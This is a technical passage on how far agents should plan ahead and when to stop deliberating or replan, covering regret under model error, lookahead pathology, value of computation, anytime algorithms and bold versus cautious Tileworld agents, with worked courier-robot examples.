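Nguyen tested these results on one simulated linear system with two state variables. When only the disturbance predictions were wrong, and by the largest amount tested, a horizon of 20 steps gave the lowest regret of the ten horizons tested between 10 and 100. When the errors affected the whole model and exceeded about 0.2 on Nguyen's scale, the controller took larger and larger actions and became useless.

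Nguyen then used a neural network to supply the model and stopped its training at different points. The table gives the resulting regret in a run of 100 steps:

| Training steps | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 727 | 3,073 | 10 million | 260 billion |
| 50 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| 500 | 52.6 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| 50,000 | 35.9 | 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

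With the best model, looking 50 steps ahead instead of 10 almost eliminated the regret. With the model from 50 training steps, looking further slightly increased the regret and then had no more effect, much as Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests. With the worst model, looking further made the results far worse. A controller that looked only 10 steps ahead gained nothing from a thousandfold increase in training. So a designer who improves an agent's model should test longer horizons again, because the improvement may not show at the old one.

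Planning takes no time in these analyses, as in the standard Markov decision process, so an agent under time pressure has a reason to look less far ahead than they suggest.

### When deeper search makes worse choices

Looking further ahead can lead to worse choices even if the environment doesn't change and the agent predicts every move correctly. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that in some two-player games, searching deeper makes a program's choices steadily worse, until they are little better than random. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. Vadim Bulitko and colleagues later found it in problems with only one agent.

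This happens because a program that cannot search to the end of a game has to estimate the value of the positions where its search stops. A deeper search compares more of these estimates, so the highest one is more likely to be much too high.

Suppose the robot can turn left for a delivery that is certainly worth 1 point, or right into a part of the hospital where every route is worth 0. Its estimates for the routes on the right have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the routes fork at every step, looking one step ahead gives two estimates, and at least one of them exceeds 1 point 29% of the time. Looking five steps ahead gives 32 estimates, and at least one exceeds 1 point 99.6% of the time, so the robot almost always wrongly turns right.

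This example is an unusually bad case because its errors are independent. In chess, positions that follow from the same move tend to have similar values and similar errors, so a bad move rarely looks good just because it has many continuations. Estimates also tend to improve as the end of a game approaches. For these reasons, chess programs usually play better when they search deeper.

Jiang and colleagues found a related effect with UCT, a search method that samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. They gave it an accurate simulator of RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot has to find valuable rocks. Whether UCT sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures, it earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A deep search with too few samples produces unreliable estimates. An agent under time pressure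 has time for fewer samples, so it may need to search less deeply even if its model is perfect.

### Traps and irreversible mistakes

The strongest reason to look further ahead is that some mistakes can't be undone. In the regret analyses, the controller can always steer back, and the effects of an early error fade. But a robot that takes a lift to a basement and gets locked in for the night can't steer back.

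A trap also changes the shape of the trade-off, because looking further ahead doesn't help the agent avoid it until the lookahead reaches it. Suppose the illustration with $d = 0.5$ also contains a trap 15 steps ahead, and the agent loses 20 points unless it sees the trap coming. An agent that looks seven steps ahead, previously the best depth, now loses 28.3 points, while one that looks 15 steps ahead loses only 9.6, despite the poor predictions.

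In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for features of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand build on two of them: how much the choice of action affects the next state, and how much better the best state is than the worst. If actions don't affect the next state at all, an agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. A trap is close to the opposite case, since one action leads to a far worse state than another.

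Volatility doesn't necessarily make traps harder to predict. Cancellations may make the robot's tenth delivery impossible to foresee, while the basement door still locks at six every evening. A designer could let the robot look only a few stops ahead for deliveries and much further along any route that includes a door it can't reopen. The designer could also use a terminal value that heavily penalizes states with no way out. Both methods require someone to know in advance what the traps look like, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar trap has only its lookahead to protect it.

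### How far people look ahead

People plan fewer steps when outcomes are less certain. Lei and Ma (2024), in *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans*, asked 100 people to move down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. Each chest showed a number of points from 1 to 9, but some were "mystery" chests that gave a random number of points instead. Players knew what proportion were mystery chests (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) but not which ones. Each person played 150 games.

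Lei and Ma fitted models to each person's choices to estimate how many moves ahead that person considered. The estimated depth fell as the proportion of mystery chests rose, and people also spent less time on their first move. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 100 other people, which replaced the mystery chests with a chance that a move would go in the opposite direction.

In the first experiment, planning less deeply saved effort but could not improve anyone's route, because the path with the most displayed points was still the best choice as long as some chests were reliable. There was also less to gain from finding that path. If 75% of the chests are mystery chests, one marked 9 is worth 6 points on average and one marked 1 is worth 4, so a displayed difference of 8 points is worth only 2 on average. In the best-fitting model, people ignored the randomness when they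 added up the points and looked fewer moves ahead. Participants tended to choose higher numbers even when every number was meaningless.

Both experiments varied noise. The chests didn't change while people were thinking, so the results don't show how far people look ahead in a volatile environment. Lei and Ma suggest a volatile version in which the numbers are reliable but may change after each move.

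In Sezener and colleagues' model, a person looks one step further along a route if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the value of the time it takes. As habits become more accurate with experience, looking further improves decisions less, so planning becomes shallower. The model suggests that a change that makes old habits wrong should deepen planning again, provided the person knows what changed and can predict its effects.

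The model also predicts shallower planning under time pressure, in line with an earlier experiment that Sezener and colleagues discuss. Participants learned a three-step decision task whose final rewards kept changing. One group had 2 seconds to decide and the other had 0.7 seconds. Both groups combined planning with habit, but the group with less time switched to habit after fewer steps.

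## Deciding when to stop thinking

When nobody imposes a time limit, an agent has to set its own. The standard answer in decision theory is to keep thinking only while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the loss from the delay. Most of the research is about estimating those two quantities quickly, because an agent that should act within five seconds can't use an estimate that takes a minute.

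### The value of a computation

Let $b$ be the agent's current beliefs and $U(a \mid b)$ the expected utility of action $a$ under those beliefs. A computation $c$, such as working out the length of one more route, changes the beliefs to $b'$, and the agent can't tell beforehand what $b'$ will be. If the agent considers one computation at a time, the value of computation is

$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_a U(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

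The first term is the expected utility of whichever action looks best after the computation, and the second is the utility of the action that looks best now. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts.

Horvitz and colleagues' *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defined such a measure and used it in a medical system called Protos. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* used one to choose search steps in a game. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same principle, as does *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

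Suppose the courier robot knows an 18-minute route and estimates that another would take 20 minutes. Half a minute of computing would reveal the second route's actual time, which is equally likely to be 14 or 26 minutes. The robot would switch if the time were 14 minutes, saving four minutes, and otherwise keep the first route. The average saving is therefore two minutes, or 1.5 after subtracting the time spent computing. But if the second route could only take 19 or 21 minutes, the computation would waste half a minute, because the robot would choose the first route either way.

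Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, compares the expected utility of stopping now with that of stopping a moment later, averaged over the plans the agent might have by then and the states the world might be in. The expected loss from thinking for another second therefore grows with the chance that the world changes in that second. Some "computations" also act on the world because, as *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* notes, an agent may have to interact with its environment to obtain an observation.

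### Anytime and contract algorithms

An agent can choose when to stop planning only if its planner has a plan ready at that moment. An *anytime algorithm* is a procedure that the agent can stop at any moment and that gives better answers the longer it runs. For example, a route planner might start with a rough route and keep shortening it. Thomas Dean coined the term in the late 1980s, and Horvitz developed much the same idea under the name "flexible computation".

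Dean and Mark Boddy used the term *performance profile* for the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. A designer estimates the profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems. In a robot simulation that Zilberstein describes, the anytime planner's routes were about 10% longer than the shortest one after about 30% of the time that a standard search needed to finish.

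A *contract algorithm* also gives better answers when it has more time, but the agent must set the total in advance. If the agent interrupts it early, it may have nothing usable. Contract algorithms are easier to build than interruptible ones, and the agent can make one interruptible by running it for one second, then again from scratch for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeping the latest finished answer. If an interruption comes just before the eight-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the best answer comes from the four-second run. In the worst case, the converted algorithm needs about four times as long to reach a given quality. In one diagnostic system, the slowdown was only about a factor of two. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* shows how to choose the best sequence of runs, with or without information about when the deadline is likely to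 fall.

Zilberstein recommends contract algorithms where the agent can predict how the value of an answer will change, and interruptible ones where change is fast and unpredictable, as in intensive care, share trading and motorway driving. A changing environment can still be predictable. If every other vehicle moves at a constant speed, for example, the agent can work out beforehand how long to think.

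Most agents also have to divide their time between different kinds of thinking. Zilberstein considers two modules whose qualities after $t$ seconds are $1 - e^{-at}$ and $1 - e^{-bt}$, and assumes that the quality of the whole is their sum. Out of a total of $t$ seconds, the first should get

$$\frac{\ln a - \ln b + bt}{a + b}$$

Suppose the first module interprets camera images with $a = 1$ and the second plans routes with $b = 0.25$. If the robot has six seconds, it should spend 2.3 on the images and 3.7 on the route. If it has less than about 1.4 seconds, it should spend all of that time on the images, because its interpretation of them improves faster at first than its route does. Time pressure can therefore change what an agent should think about, as well as how long it should think.

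### The best time to stop

A small model shows how the best deliberation time depends on volatility. Suppose that after $t$ seconds of thinking the agent has a plan of quality $1 - e^{-kt}$, where $k$ is how fast the planner improves. The plan is for an opportunity that disappears at a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, so the chance that it still exists after $t$ seconds is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the opportunity is gone, the plan is worth nothing. The expected value of thinking for $t$ seconds is

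$$V(t) = (1 - e^{-kt})\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

At the best time, the gain from another instant of thinking equals the expected loss. Setting the derivative of $V$ to zero gives

$$k e^{-kt} = \lambda (1 - e^{-kt})$$

The left side is the rate at which the plan improves. The right side is the hazard multiplied by the quality of the current plan, which is what the agent would lose. Solving for $t$ gives

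$$t^* = \frac{1}{k} \ln\left(1 + \frac{k}{\lambda}\right)$$

The table shows the results for $k = 0.5$ per second:

| Hazard $\lambda$ (per second) | Mean life of opportunity | Best time $t^*$ | Plan quality | Chance it still exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 s | 4.8 s | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 s | 1.4 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.19 s | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

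When the opportunity lasts much longer than the planning, the agent should think for only a fraction of the opportunity's mean life, $1/\lambda$, because the plan is soon good enough. When the opportunity is very brief, the best thinking time, $t^*$, is close to the whole mean life, and a faster planner hardly changes it. At $\lambda = 5$, doubling $k$ to 1 reduces $t^*$ from 0.19 to 0.18 seconds, though it nearly doubles the quality of the plan.

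At the best stopping time, the quality of the plan is always $k/(k + \lambda)$. An agent that can judge its plan's quality can therefore decide when to stop without tracking time. It should keep planning while the quality is below that threshold and act once the quality reaches it. The same rule determines when a reactive policy is enough. Suppose the agent already has a response of quality 0.6 and can improve it at the same rate, $k = 0.5$. It should act at once when $\lambda = 0.5$, because the threshold is 0.5, but keep thinking when $\lambda = 0.05$, because the threshold is then 0.91.

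The model leaves out the time it takes to carry out the plan. If that time is fixed, it lowers the expected value but doesn't change $t^*$. If better plans are also quicker to carry out, as with the courier's routes, the agent should think somewhat longer.

If the opportunity's value shrinks gradually by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$, instead of vanishing with the corresponding probability, the average result and the best time to stop thinking stay the same, and the agent avoids the risk of ending up with nothing. But if each second of delay reduces the result by a fixed amount $c$, however good the plan is, the best stopping time becomes $\ln(k/c)/k$. With $k = 0.5$, that is 4.6 seconds for $c = 0.05$ and zero for any $c$ of 0.5 or more. The fixed reduction applies in full from the first second, when the plan is still poor and the agent would lose little if the opportunity vanished.

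If delay does no harm before a hard deadline and the agent knows when the deadline is, it should think until it has just enough time left to carry out the plan. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and that acting takes no time. With $k = 0.5$, the best time to stop is after about three seconds. An agent that planned until the average deadline, at five seconds, would miss the deadline half the time.

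### Monitoring a planner as it runs

A time fixed in advance works well if the planner improves at a predictable rate, but the same planner can solve one problem quickly and get stuck on the next. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, describe how to use the planner's actual progress to decide when to stop:

1. Run the planner on many sample problems and record how likely a plan of one quality is to reach each other quality after another unit of time.
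2. Define the utility $U(q, t)$ of acting at time $t$ with a plan of quality $q$.
3. Start at the longest allowed running time, when the agent has to stop, and work backward. At each earlier time, compare the utility of stopping with the expected value of continuing and making the best choice later.
4. Store the better choice for every combination of quality and time.
5. While the planner runs, check its current quality and look up whether to stop.

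In symbols, step 3 calculates

$$V(q_i, t) = \max\left\{U(q_i, t),\ \sum_j P(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)\, V(q_j, t + \Delta t)\right\}$$

Suppose the courier robot has to leave within three minutes. Its planner starts with a rough route that takes 20 minutes, then produces a half-refined route that also takes 20, and finally a refined route that takes 14. In each minute, the planner has an 80% chance of reaching the next stage. The goal is to minimize the total time the robot spends thinking and driving.

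After two minutes with a half-refined route, stopping means a 20-minute drive. Continuing takes one more minute and then an average drive of $0.8 \times 14 + 0.2 \times 20 = 15.2$ minutes, or 16.2 in total, so the robot should continue. If it still has only the rough route after two minutes, it should leave, because it can't reach the refined route in time. The full table is:

| Minutes spent | Rough route | Half-refined route | Refined route |
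|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | continue | | |
| 1 | continue | continue | |
| 2 | stop | continue | stop |
| 3 | stop | stop | stop |

The robot takes 16.9 minutes on average if it follows the table, and 20 if it leaves at once.

Checking on a planner can also take time, for example when the agent has to estimate how far its plan is from the best one. Hansen and Zilberstein's method can account for this time and choose when to check. In this example, checking after one minute is useless because the robot will continue planning whatever it finds. Checking after two minutes is worth up to 41 seconds, compared with running the planner for all three minutes without checking. For a changing environment, they have the agent monitor the environment's state as well, so it could decide to stop planning when it learns of a ward round, for example.

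### The objection to looking one step ahead

Many systems skip the backward calculation and compare stopping now with stopping one step later. This *myopic* rule can stop too early. In the courier example, one more minute of thinking delays the robot by a minute and cannot produce anything better than a 20-minute route, so a myopic robot leaves at once and loses three minutes on average. Hansen and Zilberstein cite Horvitz and Breese, who found that a real algorithm for reasoning with probabilities could show no expected improvement in the near term but a substantial one after several steps.

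Hansen and Zilberstein give three conditions under which the myopic rule is safe: making the estimate takes negligible time, each improvement in the plan is expected to add no more than the one before, and each second of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. When all three hold, a computation that isn't worthwhile now won't become worthwhile later. Many planning problems roughly satisfy these conditions. Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program that examined many more positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which ones to examine.

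Robot motion planning often does not meet the conditions. Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, give the example of a wall with a wide gap at one end and a narrow gap in the middle. The planner usually finds the long way round first, makes small improvements to it, and then suddenly finds the short way through. In 20 runs with the same start and goal, this jump came at different times or not at all, and the recent rate of improvement is a poor guide to when it will come.

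A planner can learn a stopping rule from earlier runs. One version builds a table like Hansen and Zilberstein's. Another lets the planner run to the end on training problems, works out afterward when it should have stopped, and trains a neural network to copy those decisions. Both versions need an estimate of the shortest possible path length, since a 100-meter route may be excellent in one building and terrible in another. A second network predicts that length from a floor plan, which limits the method to flat workspaces.

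### When thinking is an action

All these rules subtract a penalty for delay from the value of the plan. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) model delay more directly. At every step, the agent either takes the action its current plan specifies or thinks while taking a "no-operation" action, like Russell and Subramanian's null action. For example, a drone that stops to think must use energy to hover or let the wind carry it away.

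The agent's choice therefore depends on a pair $(s, \chi)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $\chi$ is the state of its planner. Acting changes $s$ and leaves $\chi$ alone, while thinking can change both. These pairs form a new Markov decision process. If $Q^*$ is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal after a given choice, the value of computation is

$$\text{VOC}(s, \chi) = Q^*\big((s, \chi), \text{act}\big) - Q^*\big((s, \chi), \text{think}\big)$$

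and the agent should think when it is positive.

Solving this larger problem provably takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner on the original one. But the proof constructs the larger problem by running the planner to completion and recording every state it passes through. By then, the agent has already done the planning it was trying to avoid. The result also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress.

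Lin and colleagues therefore tested an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers that bound as it thinks. The metareasoner assumes that the next drop will be no larger than the last one and estimates how likely that drop is to change the recommended action. It also assumes that the agent will never think again after this step, but it repeats the estimate at every step, so the agent can still do so.

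They ran the method 1,000 times in each condition on a 100×100 grid with winds. To measure the potential gain, they defined the *metareasoning gap* as the expected cost of the agent's starting policy divided by that of the best possible mixture of thinking and acting. Since that mixture is too hard to compute, they replaced it with a perfect plan that requires no thinking, which gives an upper limit on the gap.

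| Environment | Starting policy's cost | Perfect plan's cost | Upper limit on gap | Result for the metareasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays put while thinking; price of thinking varies | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat every baseline |
| Agent stays put while thinking; price of acting varies | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat every baseline |
| First location very costly | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Moved away, then thought |
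| Wind moves agent while it thinks; hard to recover | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Little gain |
| Wind moves agent while it thinks; easier to recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than in the harder version |

The baselines included agents that thought for a fixed number of cycles at the start and agents that thought at random with a fixed probability. Some did well with the right setting, but that setting differed between environments, while the metareasoner needed no tuning.

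The metareasoner's weakest result came in the fourth environment, where thinking was most dangerous. Almost every wind there blew away from the goal, and an agent that thought for one to three cycles and then acted performed close to optimally. The metareasoner often did well too, but sometimes the wind carried it to a place it had never seen. It had no record of how its estimates changed there, so it stopped to think, and the wind carried it somewhere else unfamiliar. Thinking more in unfamiliar situations is a bad default if the situation gets worse while the agent thinks. The fifth environment added a wind along the top edge that could carry the agent to the goal, so the same mistake did less harm.

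The winds followed fixed probabilities, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work if the rules changed. Lin and colleagues also tried to remedy the method's myopia by predicting several cycles of thinking ahead, but errors accumulated and performance was poor.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide a limited budget between reasoning and metareasoning. Perfect metareasoning is rarely worth the computation it requires. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that an agent with a good planner would often do better without metareasoning, since it would find the same plan with less computation, but that a modest amount of metareasoning can work better than either none or perfect metareasoning.

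The regress of reasoning about reasoning matters less in practice because each further level can save less time. Suppose the courier robot uses a rule that takes 0.1 seconds and saves 20 seconds of needless planning on average. A second rule that decides whether to consult the first can save at most 0.1 seconds, so it is hardly worth building. Lin and colleagues kept their estimate quick to compute by comparing only the two most promising actions. Hansen and Zilberstein do the slow calculation before the agent starts, so the agent only has to consult a table. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained an approximation of the value of computation that was near-optimal on three kinds of problem. It remained useful in an emergency-management scenario after they counted the time it took.

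However, a precomputed rule can itself become outdated. Suppose a designer sets the agent's thinking time for a hazard of 0.05 per second, in the earlier model with $k = 0.5$, and the real hazard rises to 0.5. The agent keeps thinking for 4.8 seconds and gets an expected value of 0.08, about a third of the best possible 0.25. In the opposite case, where the agent thinks for 1.4 seconds but the hazard is only 0.05, it still gets 65% of the best value. In this model, the agent should therefore err toward stopping early when the hazard is uncertain. It could also keep several tables and switch between them as its estimate of the hazard changes.

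### Planning against the clock

An agent with a deadline may have to choose which plan to work on as well as when to stop planning. *Situated temporal planning* counts search time as part of the plan's total time. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a cook who needs a pot within 15 minutes. One pot is nearby but at the bottom of a stack, and the other is far away but easy to pick up. The cook doesn't know how long it will take to plan the movements for either pot, or to carry them out.

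When planning uses up time before a deadline, the plan most likely to succeed may be the wrong one to work on first. Suppose a courier robot has to reach a pharmacy within 12 minutes. Planning a short route takes three minutes and succeeds 85% of the time, and the drive takes four minutes. Planning a long route takes two minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, and the drive takes nine. If the robot plans the short route first and fails, the long one would get it there after 14 minutes, which is too late, so its chance of arriving on time is 85%. If it plans the long route first and fails, it still has time for the short one, so its chance is 97%.

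The ordinary value of computation measures each computation separately, so it would not account for this. Sung, Shperberg and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. They describe earlier work by Shperberg and others on a related problem, in which several searches run toward different deadlines. A simplified version of that problem is also NP-hard, but becomes manageable when the deadlines are known. For their own problem, they propose a fast approximate method. In tests on navigation and moving objects, it did almost as well as a much slower search over possible schedules.

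An agent can also plan while it moves, as the layered robots of the 1990s did. *Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) points out that a slower action can be better than a faster one that leads to the same place, because it gives the agent more time to plan its next action. Drivers make this choice when they slow down to study a map before a motorway exit.

Their planner, Slo'RTS, estimates what it might learn during each action. Suppose the courier robot is approaching a junction. The left corridor will take 10 minutes. The right one looks like 11, but is equally likely to turn out to be 7 or 15. If the robot arrives quickly, it has to go left, which takes 10 minutes. If it arrives a minute later, it will know which corridor is faster, and its average time from the junction will be $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 10 = 8.5$ minutes. Even with the extra minute, the slower approach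 saves half a minute on average.

Cserna and colleagues tested Slo'RTS on simulated grids, including a highway with exits where the agent couldn't turn back. A standard planner always chose the fast actions, while Slo'RTS slowed down before the exits and reached the goal sooner. Nothing else on the highway moved, so the only risk in slowing down was losing time. In traffic, the agent would also have to predict where other vehicles will be when it reaches the exit. If it approached more slowly, it would have to predict further ahead, and its predictions would be more likely to be wrong.

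## How long to follow a plan and when to replace it

Once an agent starts to act, its plan starts to go out of date. The agent can follow the plan to the end, check it now and then, or make a new one before every action. Frequent replanning keeps the plan current but takes time the agent could spend acting.

### Plans as a way to think less

Bratman (1987) argued that plans spare a limited agent constant reconsideration. He treated intentions as parts of larger plans that organize a person's activities over time and with other people. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent.

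A plan leaves the agent with fewer options to weigh. Someone who has decided to attend an afternoon meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore options that would make them miss it, and plan the rest of the day around it. This works only if the plan is fairly stable. A person who reconsiders the meeting every few minutes saves no effort by deciding to go. Plans should also be partial, because details about the distant future are often not worth working out. A person can decide to buy a book and work out the route and method of payment later.

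In the proposed design, a quick test called a filter discards new options that conflict with the current plan. A second test, the *filter override*, runs alongside it and picks out conflicting options that seem important enough to consider anyway. The override acts as a replanning trigger by making the agent deliberate about whether to change the plan.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and *bold* when it carries on. Their example is a repair robot called Rosie, which arrives with a new picture tube for a faulty screen. If someone has only turned the contrast down, Rosie should reconsider, because adjusting the contrast is much cheaper than replacing the tube. But if the old tube can be repaired, and repairing it is only slightly better than replacing it, comparing the two options could take longer than the better choice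 saves, so Rosie should fit the new tube. An agent can therefore be right to pass up an improvement that it would have chosen if it had reconsidered.

No override can get every case right. If the designer makes it less sensitive to avoid fruitless deliberation, the agent will miss more worthwhile changes. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much wasted deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

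### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 to test this design. In the original version, an agent pushes tiles across a grid to fill holes that appear and disappear, and each hole is worth some number of points. Many later versions leave out the tiles and let the agent fill a hole by walking to it. Researchers also began to use "bold" and "cautious" for an agent's general policy, where a bold agent finishes its plan before planning again and a cautious one replans before every step.

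Kinny and Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). When planning was slow, the bold agent did better because the cautious one spent most of its time planning. When planning was fast, cautious agents caught up with bold ones in worlds that changed quickly, where a bold agent often kept walking toward a hole that had already disappeared. When they then let the agents replan whenever their target disappeared, the bold agent did best at every rate of change.

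An agent that can detect when its target disappears should usually stay committed to its plan until that happens, even in a world that changes quickly. People often summarize these experiments as "bold for slow worlds, cautious for fast ones", but this describes, at best, agents that plan quickly and don't notice when their target disappears. Cariani gives a version of the same summary in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, using "stubborn" instead of "bold".

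Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld, where tiles and holes had shapes and the agent had to refuel. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed. The most committed agent rarely reconsidered before finishing its plan, and it scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its advantage grew as the rate of change increased, then shrank. At the slowest and fastest rates, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

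Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them has little benefit. As the world speeds up, this benefit grows, but the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each good opportunity it passes up matters more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

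Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, tested conditions that favored the cautious agent: planning took no time, and the bold agent never replanned before finishing its plan. The bold agent still did better until the world advanced about 28 steps for each step the agent took, and the cautious agent did better beyond that.

They also built an adaptive agent that adjusted its commitment to a plan as it went. At each step, it divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last deliberated, and it reconsidered if its target was farther away than the result. If the average distance was 10 and two holes had probably appeared, the threshold was five steps, so the agent would continue toward a target three steps away but reconsider one eight steps away. When planning carried no penalty, the adaptive agent beat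 both fixed policies at every speed. When the penalty was large, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

The adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as the world sped up, which makes sense, but also as planning got slower. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more can change during a longer planning period, so the agent should replan sooner. However, their rule for Tileworld doesn't subtract the time that planning takes. Slow planning gives more holes time to appear, which prompts the agent to replan again even though replanning now takes longer. The drop in commitment under slow planning probably reflects this rule more than the best policy.

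### Choosing a commitment length

A simple model shows how the best commitment length depends on planning time and volatility. Suppose that making a plan takes as long as carrying out $c$ steps, and that the agent carries out $n$ steps before it plans again. The first step is always valid. Before each later step, there is a probability $p$ that a change invalidates the plan, after which its remaining steps achieve nothing. The expected number of valid steps is

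$$1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

The agent loses the planning time and all the invalid steps. Dividing by $n$ gives the loss per step:

$$L(n) = 1 + \frac{1}{n}\left[c - \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\right]$$

When changes are rare, this is roughly $c/n + p(n-1)/2$. The first part is the planning time spread over $n$ steps, which shrinks as the agent commits to more of them. The second is the share of steps that the agent wastes on a stale plan, which grows. The total is lowest near

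$$n = \sqrt{2c/p}$$

The table shows the exact results when planning takes as long as two steps ($c = 2$):

| Chance of invalidation, $p$ | Best $n$ | $\sqrt{2c/p}$ | Loss at best $n$ | Loss when replanning every step | Loss with a perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 | 20 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 11 | 10 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.16 | 7 | 5 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.32 |

The best commitment length roughly doubles if planning takes four times as long, and roughly halves if changes become four times as frequent. The designer doesn't need exact estimates of either quantity, because the loss changes slowly near the best commitment length. At $p = 0.01$, committing to 10 steps instead of 21 raises the loss from 0.19 to 0.24, and committing to 42 raises it to 0.23.

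The model also helps to explain why planning speed mattered so much in Tileworld. When $c = 2$, an agent that carries out 30-step plans to the end loses less at every $p$ in the table than one that replans before every step. Even at $p = 0.16$, it loses 0.86 and the other agent loses 2. When $c = 0.1$, the better policy depends on how fast the world changes. The agent with 30-step plans loses 0.02 at $p = 0.001$ and 0.80 at $p = 0.16$, while the agent that replans before every step loses 0.10 at both.

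When $c$ is greater than $1/p$, a plan takes longer to make than it is expected to last. No commitment length then brings the loss below 1, the loss from doing nothing useful. With $c = 2$, this happens once $p$ exceeds 0.5. The agent then needs a faster planner or a reactive policy.

Invalid steps can also do harm. If the agent needs an extra step to undo each one, the best commitment length at $p = 0.01$ falls from 21 to 15. If an invalid step could lead into a trap, the agent should check even more often.

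*Smoothed Online Combinatorial Optimization Using Imperfect Predictions* (2022) studies a related problem, in which an agent makes a series of decisions from uncertain predictions and incurs a penalty whenever it changes its decision. The paper recommends a planning window in which the total uncertainty is of the same order as the switching penalty. The simple model above balances similar quantities. At the best commitment length, the expected number of wasted steps is about $pn^2/2$, which equals $c$, so the agent should replan when it expects to have wasted about as much time as a new plan would take.

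### Replanning when something changes

With a fixed commitment length, the agent sometimes replaces a plan that is still good or keeps following one that has become invalid. If it could detect every invalidation immediately and without adding to the loss, it could replan only when needed. Plans would last $1/p$ steps on average, and each new one would add $c$ to the loss, so the average loss would be $cp$ per step. At $p = 0.01$, that is 0.02, compared with 0.19 for a fixed length.

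Real triggers sometimes fire when nothing has changed, and sometimes miss a change. If a trigger catches every change but also fires by mistake on 4% of steps, then with $c = 2$ and $p = 0.01$ the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If it instead never fires by mistake but misses one change in five, the agent needs a backup schedule, because otherwise it could follow a stale plan indefinitely. Even with the best schedule, replanning after about 44 steps, the loss is again about 0.10. In this example, missing a fifth of the changes is about as harmful as four false alarms for every real change. With slower planning, each false alarm would take up more time.

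In *event-triggered control*, a controller recomputes its actions when a measurement crosses a threshold, instead of at regular intervals. The courier robot could compare its actual arrival time at each ward with the planned time and replan if it is late by more than a set threshold. Suppose ordinary delays follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. A threshold of 20 seconds would trigger a false alarm at about 16% of stops, and a threshold of 60 seconds at only about 0.1%. But if a lift fault added 40 seconds to the average journey, the lower threshold would detect the fault at the first stop 84% of the time, and the higher one only 16% of the time.

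The robot also has to keep measuring between plans. If a sensor fails, the robot may mistake the lack of a trigger for a sign that its plan still works, which is another reason for a backup schedule. A minimum interval between replans helps when a measurement close to the threshold makes the trigger fire repeatedly.

A trigger should respond to changes that matter to the current plan. Schut and Wooldridge describe a method by Veloso, Pollack and Cox that monitors the features of the world on which the plan depends. If the courier robot chose the east lift because the west one was out of service, it should monitor the west lift, but it can ignore a blocked corridor that isn't on its route. General-purpose monitors are hard to design because the relevant features differ between tasks.

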